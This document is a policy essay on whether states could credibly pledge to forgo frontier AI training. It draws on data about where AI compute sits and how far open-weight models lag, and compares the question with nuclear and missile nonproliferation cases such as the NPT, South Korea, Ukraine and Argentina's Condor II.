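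Newer figures come from tracking chips through customs records instead of looking for clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries have the remaining 18 per cent. The American share of new computing power is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's results.

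Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that other countries will still trail the United States in 2031, when China will have about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries outside the United States 11 per cent.

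### The United States and China

Companies in the United States and China do nearly all frontier training. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for almost all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

The United States clearly has a capability worth renouncing. China does too, because its models are only months behind, though its companies trained them with much smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max, a large model Alibaba released in September 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 but not Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. China might therefore give up little at first by accepting a high limit, but a low one would end most of what its leading companies do.

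China could train larger models than these. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months.

### States with developers further behind

Several countries have organisations that train language models: Mistral in France, LG and Naver in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Preferred Networks in Japan, and the Indian companies behind EKA-1 and its sister models. These countries mainly lack computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American site, the cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in New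 Carlisle, Indiana. South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. France is planning a gigawatt-scale site, but it will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a pledge from any of these states would not block anything its companies could do soon. That could change for the European Union if it builds its five gigafactories and runs them as one cluster. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would already stop projects in several of these countries.

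### Hosts and chip suppliers

Some states matter because of the data centers on their territory. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example, since foreign companies want to build there and Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it with the United States as the most competitive place to build. Developers are also planning sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, according to Europe 2031.

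A country that hosts AI chips does not necessarily control them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location often does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach it through the cloud. The host's government can still refuse permits and electricity to a company that wants to train a forbidden model, although its authority over foreign companies raises legal problems. If the host renounced frontier development, companies would have one fewer place to train such a model. But as long as most chips are in the United States, an American company that lost access to one host could usually move the training run home.

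A state that chips pass through can matter more than its own computing power suggests. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than the 480,000 that a five-month frontier run would need. Better customs enforcement in Malaysia might therefore restrain frontier training more than a Malaysian promise not to train frontier models.

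The same is true of the states that control a step in making chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, also does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. South Korean companies make much of that memory, Japanese companies supply equipment and materials, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that a single component can matter a great deal. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

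A promise by any of these four states to sell only to states that accept inspections would change much more than a promise not to train. But their governments may not be able to control sales by themselves, because neither being a supplier's home country nor hosting its factories is enough on its own to give a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the supply chain positions held by a country's companies from those held by factories on its soil. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions but Swiss territory to only one, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four.

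### What open-weight models change

How much a state loses by renouncing training depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. This gap, about the size of the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar figure of 4.4 months from Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models.

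The lag of open models behind closed ones changes with every release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

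The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a separate index for hacking and related tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the true overall lag is closer to eight months than four, which is still much shorter than the two years it takes to build a very large data centre.

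Running the best open models takes many AI chips. The weights of Kimi K3 fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it uses at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on the index Mozilla used. Many governments could afford 64 chips, but the MIRI draft would put a cluster of that size under monitoring.

A ministry in Seoul or Paris can run an open-weight model such as Kimi on its own machines, so it loses less if the national developer has to stop training larger models. But it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish new models.

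Free models reduce what the pledge achieves for the other parties. A state that has not signed can download the same weights and train them further for a small fraction of the original cost. If an American or Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, promises by fifty other states not to build one will not keep it from spreading. Again, it is the American and Chinese governments that could prevent this. They would have to restrict publication as well as training, so a pledge that covers only training runs would not be enough.

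### Is a pledge without capacity empty?

Sceptics can argue that a state that cannot build frontier AI gives up nothing by renouncing it. Supporters can reply that this is the best time to ask a state to renounce it, because it has little to give up. The only evidence is an analogy with the early signatories of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Ireland had campaigned since 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. It has never had a nuclear weapons programme, so its promise probably prevented nothing directly. But the NPT could enter into force only after 40 states had ratified it in addition to the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and states like Ireland supplied many of those ratifications. An AI treaty with a similar rule would also need such states to ratify it. The middle-power coalition would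 count economic output and population instead of the number of states, so small states would do little to bring its agreement into force.

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1969, long before it could have built a bomb. It later tried to enrich uranium in secret, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Libya and Iran also signed in 1968. Libya admitted in 2003 that it had pursued nuclear weapons, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work. These governments broke their early promise when their interests changed, and the treaty's inspections missed a great deal.

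Iraq and Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their undeclared nuclear work was a violation. The IAEA had a right to inspect and a legal basis for reporting them to the Security Council. India, which had refused to sign, broke no promise under the treaty when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Similarly, a pledge by a state that lacks the capacity to develop frontier AI barely restrains what it does now, but can settle in advance what other states may inspect and object to. That benefit is much smaller without inspection rights.

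The ease of making early pledges is a weaker argument for them. If a government gives up nothing when it makes a promise, the promise is little evidence of whether the government will keep it once that requires a sacrifice. Whether it ever does depends on the compute limit. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, falling chip prices will bring more states within reach of it every year, and early promises will begin to constrain them. If the limit rises with the frontier, most states will remain far below it and their promises may never be tested.

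Other states should also avoid rewarding an early pledge as though it removed a present danger. They could reasonably offer recognition, training in the use of AI or cheaper access to hosted models, but not large deliveries of chips, unless the chips had controls that prevented a forbidden training run.

### How a state's position could change

A state may gain ground fastest as a place to build data centres by connecting them to power sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres and found that how soon they get power matters more than tax breaks or electricity prices. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million during its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second in their ranking. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, and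 a war that slowed construction by 18 months would drop the United Arab Emirates to fourth.

That ranking shows where companies would want to build, so a state that moves up it can become a host. To become a frontier developer, the state would also need researchers and a secure claim on the chips, and the computing power it needs keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the share of new computing power held by a country that bought the same amount every year would fall by more than half in the first year.

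States could move up faster if they pooled their resources, as the five gigafactories would allow, or if the leaders paused. A new training method that needed far fewer chips would most help states that already have good researchers, such as France, Japan and South Korea. A state with no H100s could also move up faster if suppliers delivered 100,000 unrestricted ones in return for a pledge.

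## What persuaded states to forgo nuclear weapons

A supplier that offers chips, models or protection in return for a pledge to renounce frontier AI development is relying on a capable state to accept the offer and stop. No state has yet faced that choice over AI, but many have faced a similar one over nuclear weapons. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945. Nine have them today. Many of the others had an ally's protection, help with nuclear power and reason to fear punishment at the same time, so researchers disagree about what stopped them.

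### Protection by an ally

The usual explanation is that a state with a nuclear-armed protector has less need for its own nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this explanation with a statistical analysis of many states and a case study of South Korea, and found that states with a security guarantee were significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The details of the guarantee seem to matter too. Narang, in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, found that states whose alliances had more precise terms and closer military ties spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a nuclear weapon.

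But twelve of 27 states under American protection still explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to a count that the political scientist Nicholas Miller cites in *Article Review 50* (2016). Guarantees may still have helped, because the United States tended to protect states under threat, which had the most reason to want nuclear weapons. A fair test would compare them with equally threatened states that had no protector, and there are few of those.

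Reiter (2014) argues in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* that a threatened state worries both about abandonment, or having to fight alone, and about entrapment, or being dragged into its protector's war. It may therefore refuse some kinds of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil.

### West Germany

West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer renounced nuclear weapons in 1954, which *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes as a precondition for joining NATO and rearming. West Germany had about as much protection as any ally could get, with American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American troops stationed there. It still wanted more say over those weapons and supported a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries. The United States dropped the plan in the mid-1960s as it moved towards agreeing the NPT with the Soviet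 Union.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection persuaded allies to forgo nuclear weapons only because Washington also threatened to withdraw it. In his theory, a weaker ally can never be sure that its protector will keep its promise, so it wants a weapon as insurance. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't. An important piece of his evidence is a February 1968 conversation in which the American national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told a senior German politician, Rainer Barzel, that a German nuclear weapon would tear the alliance apart.

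Lanoszka doubts that this threat was decisive. Bonn had already ruled out its own weapon, Barzel apparently left the threat out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the NPT. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) describes a bitter domestic debate in which the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, feared that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". The treaty's leading supporter, Willy Brandt, became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed the treaty that November.

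The United States also had less economic leverage over West Germany than its size suggests. It wanted West Germany to buy American weapons to offset the cost of stationing troops there. West Germany agreed, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement it paid only $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. American officials could threaten to withdraw the troops, but the United States also needed them there. An American threat to cut the Netherlands off from AI would have a similar weakness, because the chip industry needs Dutch lithography machines.

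West Germany may also have had less nuclear ambition to restrain than Gerzhoy believes. In 1969 French officials told Britain that West Germany had secret plutonium projects. British intelligence investigated for months and found no evidence of a military programme. Bollfrass recounts this in *Strategic Gossip* and argues that several researchers have exaggerated Germany's intentions, partly by treating shared NATO projects as signs of a national one. The major datasets disagree about whether West Germany ever pursued nuclear weapons. The case counts as a failure of American protection if it did, but may count as a success if it didn't. With so few cases, coding decisions like this can affect the statistical results.

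### South Korea and Taiwan

The evidence of American pressure is clearer in South Korea. In 1970, President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions there, which would cut the force from 61,000 troops to about 40,000. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had sent some 50,000 soldiers to fight in Vietnam, and his government thought this would keep American troops in South Korea. He protested, set up two agencies to look into making nuclear weapons, and began a secret programme in 1972.

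North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in 1968, but he started South Korea's nuclear weapons programme only after the United States announced that it would withdraw troops. The number of American nuclear weapons in the country had stayed the same. Lanoszka concludes that allies judge a security guarantee more by the troops stationed with them than by nuclear weapons.

American officials had discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme by the end of 1974. They threatened to stop financing the country's Kori 2 nuclear power station and persuaded France to withdraw its help with a plant for separating plutonium. South Korea imported more than half its energy and depended on American reactor technology and fuel. President Gerald Ford also shelved plans for further cuts to American troops in South Korea. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plutonium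 plant.

Some later interviews suggest that Washington also threatened to end the alliance, but Lanoszka finds no document that proves this. A British ambassador's note from the time mentions only threats to cut economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka also questions Gerzhoy's theory because threatening to abandon an ally may strengthen the fear that made it want a weapon.

South Korea's restraint was incomplete. President Jimmy Carter ordered a full withdrawal of US troops in 1977, and suspicions of a weapons programme returned, although the withdrawal never took place. South Korean plutonium research broke safeguards rules as late as the early 1980s.

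Taiwan moved towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. American pressure ended its work on separating plutonium in the 1970s, but Taiwan later resumed nuclear weapons work. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. The American defence treaty with Taiwan had ended eight years earlier, but Taiwan still depended on American arms and trade. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller's doctoral thesis, uses Taiwan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

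Chip suppliers could exploit a state's dependence in the same way. A state planning a large data centre has very few companies to buy chips from, much as South Korea depended on suppliers for reactors and fuel. But Ford combined pressure with reassurance, and he acted while the South Korean programme was at an early stage. A state that already had enough chips for a frontier training run would be much harder to stop.

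### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

Miller (2014) finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that, since Congress made the threat of US sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred new nuclear weapons programmes but have usually failed against existing ones. He attributes the apparently poor record of the sanctions the United States actually imposed to a selection effect. Governments that fear sanctions never start a programme, so most of those sanctioned had already decided to accept the penalty. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, says nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple had done so since.

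His thesis also finds that the states most dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policy began. But dependent states may have differed in other ways, and more states were joining the NPT at the same time. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it is debatable how much other governments learned from those cases.

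If Miller is right, suppliers should announce the penalty for forbidden training before any state starts, because it would be less effective afterwards. They should also give violators a reason to return to compliance. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a government agrees to stop.

Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that dual-use technology makes it easier for a government to back down, because it can end forbidden work while denying that it ever broke the rules. AI chips are also dual-use, so a state could abandon a forbidden training run and claim that it had always meant the cluster for permitted work. The chips' dual use would also make the original breach harder to prove.

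### When the reward increases the capability

Civilian nuclear help was the NPT's main reward for restraint, but it may have made weapons easier to build. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000, and found that states receiving help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, increased the risk. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, which secretly experimented with separating plutonium between 1988 and 1992 using material from its Tehran research reactor.

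Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own technical assistance. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to engage in weapons activity. This is awkward for the IAEA, which both provides the assistance and checks whether states keep their promises not to build weapons.

One reply is that suppliers chose their partners for strategic reasons. Fuhrmann himself found in later work that they used nuclear aid to strengthen allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. Such states often had dangerous neighbours, which could explain both the aid and the interest in weapons. Another reply is that only some nuclear technology is dangerous. Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics who answered Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), stresses sensitive help such as weapon designs and plants for enriching uranium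 or separating plutonium.

Miller offers a third reply in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. A nuclear energy programme gives a state more technical ability, but it also attracts attention and makes the state more vulnerable to sanctions. He finds that states with such programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann's warning applies more strongly to AI chips than to reactors, because a state can use unrestricted chips for a forbidden training run without modifying them. Miller's reply also applies if the state has to keep buying chips. Hosted models carry less risk, although a state could still distill them to train its own models.

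### The treaty and the powers behind it

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT and that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. But membership may reflect restraint that already existed, because the states that never wanted the weapons were also the most willing to join.

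In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from states' existing willingness to accept nuclear treaties, which they estimated for each state. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty helps by giving states better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and by strengthening domestic opposition to breaking it.

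Other researchers have reached different conclusions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies with conflicting results and asks whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect. Almost every state has joined the NPT, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the great powers a larger role, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to force some states to comply. They argue that this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for benefits. Their evidence comes from the treaty's negotiation and from data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. In their view, the regime greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but rewards alone would not have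 been enough.

An AI pledge made in late 2026 would lack that joint enforcement, because Washington and Beijing had not agreed on any limit to enforce. A state that lost access to American chips for breaking its pledge might be able to turn to China, although China's own chip shortage would limit what it could supply.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons already on its soil, and one of the states that had promised to respect its borders later invaded it. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, more than 1,800 warheads for them and about 2,600 tactical nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Other counts differ, but the arsenal was the third-largest in the world.

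Ukraine could not simply use the nuclear weapons on its territory, because Moscow kept operational control. *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) reports researcher George Bogden's claim that Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and taken full control within 12 to 18 months.

Before independence, Ukraine's leaders said they wanted the country to be free of nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* describes how they later sought recognition of Ukraine as a rightful heir to part of the Soviet arsenal. According to the Belfer Center, they were worried about Russia and wanted a fair deal. Claiming ownership of the warheads gave them something to bargain with. In a 1993 poll, 45.3 per cent of respondents wanted Ukraine to be a nuclear power, while 35 per cent preferred disarmament.

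In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement that set out the financial terms. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply Ukrainian power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would provide at least $175 million to help with disarmament.

The Budapest Memorandum followed on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine also joined the NPT. *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022) quotes its central promises. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. None of them promised to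 fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. It could veto any action against itself in the Security Council.

Some Ukrainians conclude that disarmament was a mistake made under pressure. Euromaidan Press says that the United States threatened Ukraine with isolation and that Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas. United24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace* says that Ukrainian and American experts warned in the 1990s that the weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent.

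Others reply that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* argues that Ukraine did not own the weapons and that giving them up spared it a heavy financial and political burden. This is the more convincing account of Ukraine's options in 1994. Even if Bogden is right about the codes, Ukraine would have needed at least a year to take control of the weapons while Moscow and Washington tried to stop it, and it would then have had to maintain the arsenal. But the assurances failed regardless of who had the codes.

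A state that hosts foreign chips under remote control would be in a position like Ukraine's, because someone else could disable the hardware on its territory. It would lose less by giving up the chips than their number suggests. A stronger state's promise not to use advanced AI against it would have the same weakness as the Budapest assurances, because the promise would come from the state it had reason to fear. Ukraine could not get its warheads back after handing them over, but a state that renounced frontier training and kept its own chips could more easily reverse its decision if others broke their promises.

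### Would access alone be enough?

West Germany and South Korea had American protection as well as American technology, so their restraint does not show whether technology alone would have been enough. An ally's nuclear weapons can protect a state that has none, because an attacker has to fear retaliation. A leading state's AI is a less complete substitute for an ally's own. It could strengthen the ally's defences, but it would not stop the ally from falling behind economically or losing access later.

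The nuclear bargain most like an AI pledge concerns technology that makes reactor fuel but can also make material for weapons. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that supplier countries stop selling this technology to states that did not already have it, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration tried bilateral deals instead. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and separating plutonium in return for cooperation on nuclear power. It has since built four large reactors and kept its promise.

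The United Arab Emirates' case is encouraging for supporters of an access bargain, but it was an easy test because the country had no enrichment plant to give up, could buy fuel from several countries, and hosted American forces.

Stronger evidence that access alone can be enough would come from a state that gave up the forbidden technology only in return for access, although it could build the technology, had a clear motive to do so and had no powerful protector. Argentina's decision to abandon its Condor II missile may come closer to this. To be convincing, a case would need internal records showing that the offer changed the government's decision, and the state would have to keep its promise after a supplier cut it off or a rival moved ahead. For AI, the most useful comparison would be between states that had similar data centres and developers and received the same chips and model access,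 some with an American defence guarantee and some without. If both groups stayed below the limit after a suspension like the one in June 2026, access alone would look much more likely to be enough.

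## Argentina's Condor II missile and entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime

In 1990, Argentina halted work on the Condor II, a ballistic missile it was developing with foreign money and technology. It handed over most of the parts in 1993, and late that year it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the group of countries that had tried to stop the project. The case is the closest precedent for a state giving up a programme to join an international regime. Unlike West Germany and South Korea, Argentina had no American troops on its soil to protect it.

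### A club of suppliers

The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany announced the MTCR in April 1987. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, describes it as a voluntary arrangement with no treaty or enforcement agency. Members follow common guidelines for exporting a shared list of controlled goods. They normally refuse to sell rockets that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, or their main parts, and they never sell the factories that make them. They decide case by case on dual-use goods such as propellants and navigation instruments.

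The regime's founders set the payload threshold at 500 kg, which they took to be the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range threshold at 300 km, to suit compact regions such as the Middle East. Because a rocket can fly farther with a lighter load, the United States insisted, in a dispute with China, on judging a missile by its capability rather than its advertised range. In January 1993, members extended the controls to missiles of any size intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

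The list also covers rockets that launch satellites, because they use almost the same technology as ballistic missiles. A country can therefore import parts for a space programme and use them to build a weapon, a problem similar to that of dual-use compute. The MTCR now has 35 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

### A missile with foreign partners

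After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the Condor II was meant to have a range of more than 1,000 km with a 500 kg payload. The CIA estimated a range of 750 to 1,000 km with about the same payload. Both estimates are at least two and a half times the MTCR's range limit.

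The air force needed foreign help to build the Condor II. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010) records that an Egyptian delegation, also representing Iraq, signed a $3.2 billion agreement in Buenos Aires in October 1984. Egypt and Iraq would each receive 200 missiles and factories to make more. President Raúl Alfonsín approved the deal by secret decree in April 1985. Consen, a group of companies based in Switzerland, brought in engineers and technology from Western Europe. The air force spent $300 million building a factory at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba, with 45 buildings, many underground.

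Accounts of the financing differ. According to the chronology, Iraq paid for much of the project. Oscar Camilión, who became Argentina's defence minister in 1993, told the Los Angeles Times (*Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, 1993) that he doubted Iraq or Egypt had financed it directly, though some money might have been "of Arab origin".

By 1984, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was pressing West Germany to stop helping the Condor II project. Bowen says some MTCR members enforced its guidelines poorly, and their companies continued to supply the project. The pressure increased in 1988. In August, Argentina cancelled a public test launch after objections from the United States and from its own foreign ministry, and in September the MTCR's members made stopping the Condor II a priority. Consen filed for bankruptcy in June 1989, Egypt had left the project by that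 September, and the missile never flew.

### From announcement to removal

Carlos Menem became president in July 1989, when prices were rising by 150 per cent a month and Argentina was $4 billion behind on its $64 billion foreign debt. In September, President George H. W. Bush urged him to suspend the missile project. A Pentagon official told the head of Argentina's air force, José Juliá, that the country would get no American credit or assistance unless the project ended. Menem said publicly that he would continue it.

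Menem's government announced on 21 April 1990 that it had frozen the Condor II project because of "a political decision and lack of funds". A few days later, Menem added that he wanted to avoid a confrontation with the United States. When Juliá told an American official in May that the project had died, the official replied that it "has died many times, but still it continues dying".

In July 1990, Menem secretly dissolved the consortium that was supposed to develop and export the missile, and in October he told Bush that the programme was "completely deactivated". According to a CIA report cited by the Federation of American Scientists, he had officially ended it by November. American officials who toured the sites in January 1991 were not convinced.

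Menem's ministers then argued for 43 days over what to do with the programme. On 28 May 1991, Menem signed decree 995/91, which ordered its "complete and irreversible cancellation". (The Nuclear Threat Initiative also lists the decree under 28 August, but it cites the official gazette of 3 June, so the May date must be right.) The decree transferred the programme's staff, buildings and equipment to a new civilian space agency, CONAE, which reported to the president. It also gave the defence ministry 30 days to list everything.

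The air force resisted, and in May 1991 its officers refused to let American observers into Falda del Carmen, although Menem had approved the visit. The air force later obstructed the inventory. Ernesto Crespo, its former commander, said that giving up the missile would make Argentina a "banana republic", and was put under house arrest for 30 days. In August 1992, the first stages of 14 missiles were still in storage at the factory, and nobody could account for some of the guidance systems.

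In January 1993, Argentina shipped 14 engines to Spain, along with 17 or 30 airframes, depending on the report. The plan was to send them on to the United States for destruction. Spanish experts watched the loading, and the Argentine government invited MTCR members to inspect the cargo.

American officials said important parts were missing, and hard-line air force officers were reportedly withholding them. In September, the government recovered two guidance systems, three computers and some launch equipment, and sent them to Spain too. Camilión declared the work finished, but the United States still wanted an X-ray machine, a grinder and a mixer for solid fuel, and some drawings and software. Argentina wanted to keep the machines until it knew whether it could use the factory for peaceful purposes. The MTCR's *8th Plenary Meeting* (1993) records that members welcomed Argentina when they met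 in Switzerland from 29 November to 2 December.

### Why Argentina gave up the missile

Bowen attributes the end of the project largely to the MTCR embargo and American diplomatic pressure. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the MTCR restricted access to both expertise and money, and the funding arrangement with Iraq broke down. Juliá told American officials in September 1989 that work on the guidance system had stopped months earlier for lack of money. The programme was already in serious trouble when Menem froze it.

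Debt gave the government a reason to end the Condor II project publicly. Domingo Cavallo, Menem's foreign minister and later his economy minister, concluded that Argentina could not have good relations with Washington or get World Bank help with its debt while the project continued. Blinder connects the decision with "peripheral realism", the Argentine scholar Carlos Escudé's theory that a weak country could do more for its own development by staying close to the great powers. The theory was influential in Menem's government.

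The dispute was also about who governed Argentina. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the air force chief kept direct control of the missile after civilian rule returned. Menem moved the programme to CONAE, taking it away from the officers who most wanted to continue it. He had strengthened his position in December 1990, when loyal troops put down an army revolt in less than a day.

The wish to join the MTCR probably explains the government's later efforts to recover parts from its own air force much better than it explains the decision to stop work. The defence minister first said that Argentina was considering membership in May 1991, more than a year after the freeze, and the government applied that August. By September 1993, the United States was offering to sponsor Argentina if it handed over all the sensitive material.

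### What Argentina received

The benefits came in stages, and the first came before Argentina had given up anything.

| Date | Benefit | What Argentina had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Congress ended a ban on American arms sales dating from 1977 | Menem had recently said the project would continue |
| August 1991 | NASA agreed to help develop Argentina's first satellite | Ordered the programme's cancellation |
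| February 1993 | Permission to buy American advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems | Passed export controls and shipped the first parts |
| March 1993 | American support for full MTCR membership | Same as in February |
| November–December 1993 | MTCR membership | Handed over most of the missing parts |

The United States used the satellite as leverage. In September 1990, an American embassy official said there would be no joint launch until Argentina cleared up the questions about the Condor II. NASA launched the satellite in 1996, but a power failure in the launch rocket made it useless after a few orbits.

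Membership made it easier for Argentina to buy missile and space technology. Like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, however, it did not oblige anyone to sell, and American officials still decided on exports to members case by case. Membership also did not end Britain's arms embargo on Argentina, which Britain relaxed only in December 1998.

### Easier terms for Brazil

In September 1993, the American government published its conditions for new members. *Non Proliferation & Export Control Policy (1993)* says they must accept international non-proliferation standards, enforce export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". They could keep civilian space rockets. Bowen compares this exception to the NPT's treatment of civilian nuclear power.

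The change came too late for Argentina, which joined without a satellite launcher. Brazil joined in 1995 and kept its launcher, which the MTCR had once tried to stop. It could now import parts for the launcher from other members. Russia joined the same year and kept even its long-range missiles. In 1997, as Brazil prepared to launch its rocket, Alfonsín called the cancellation of the Condor a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture". The government replied that Brazil had followed the rules, while Argentina had built its missile in secret.

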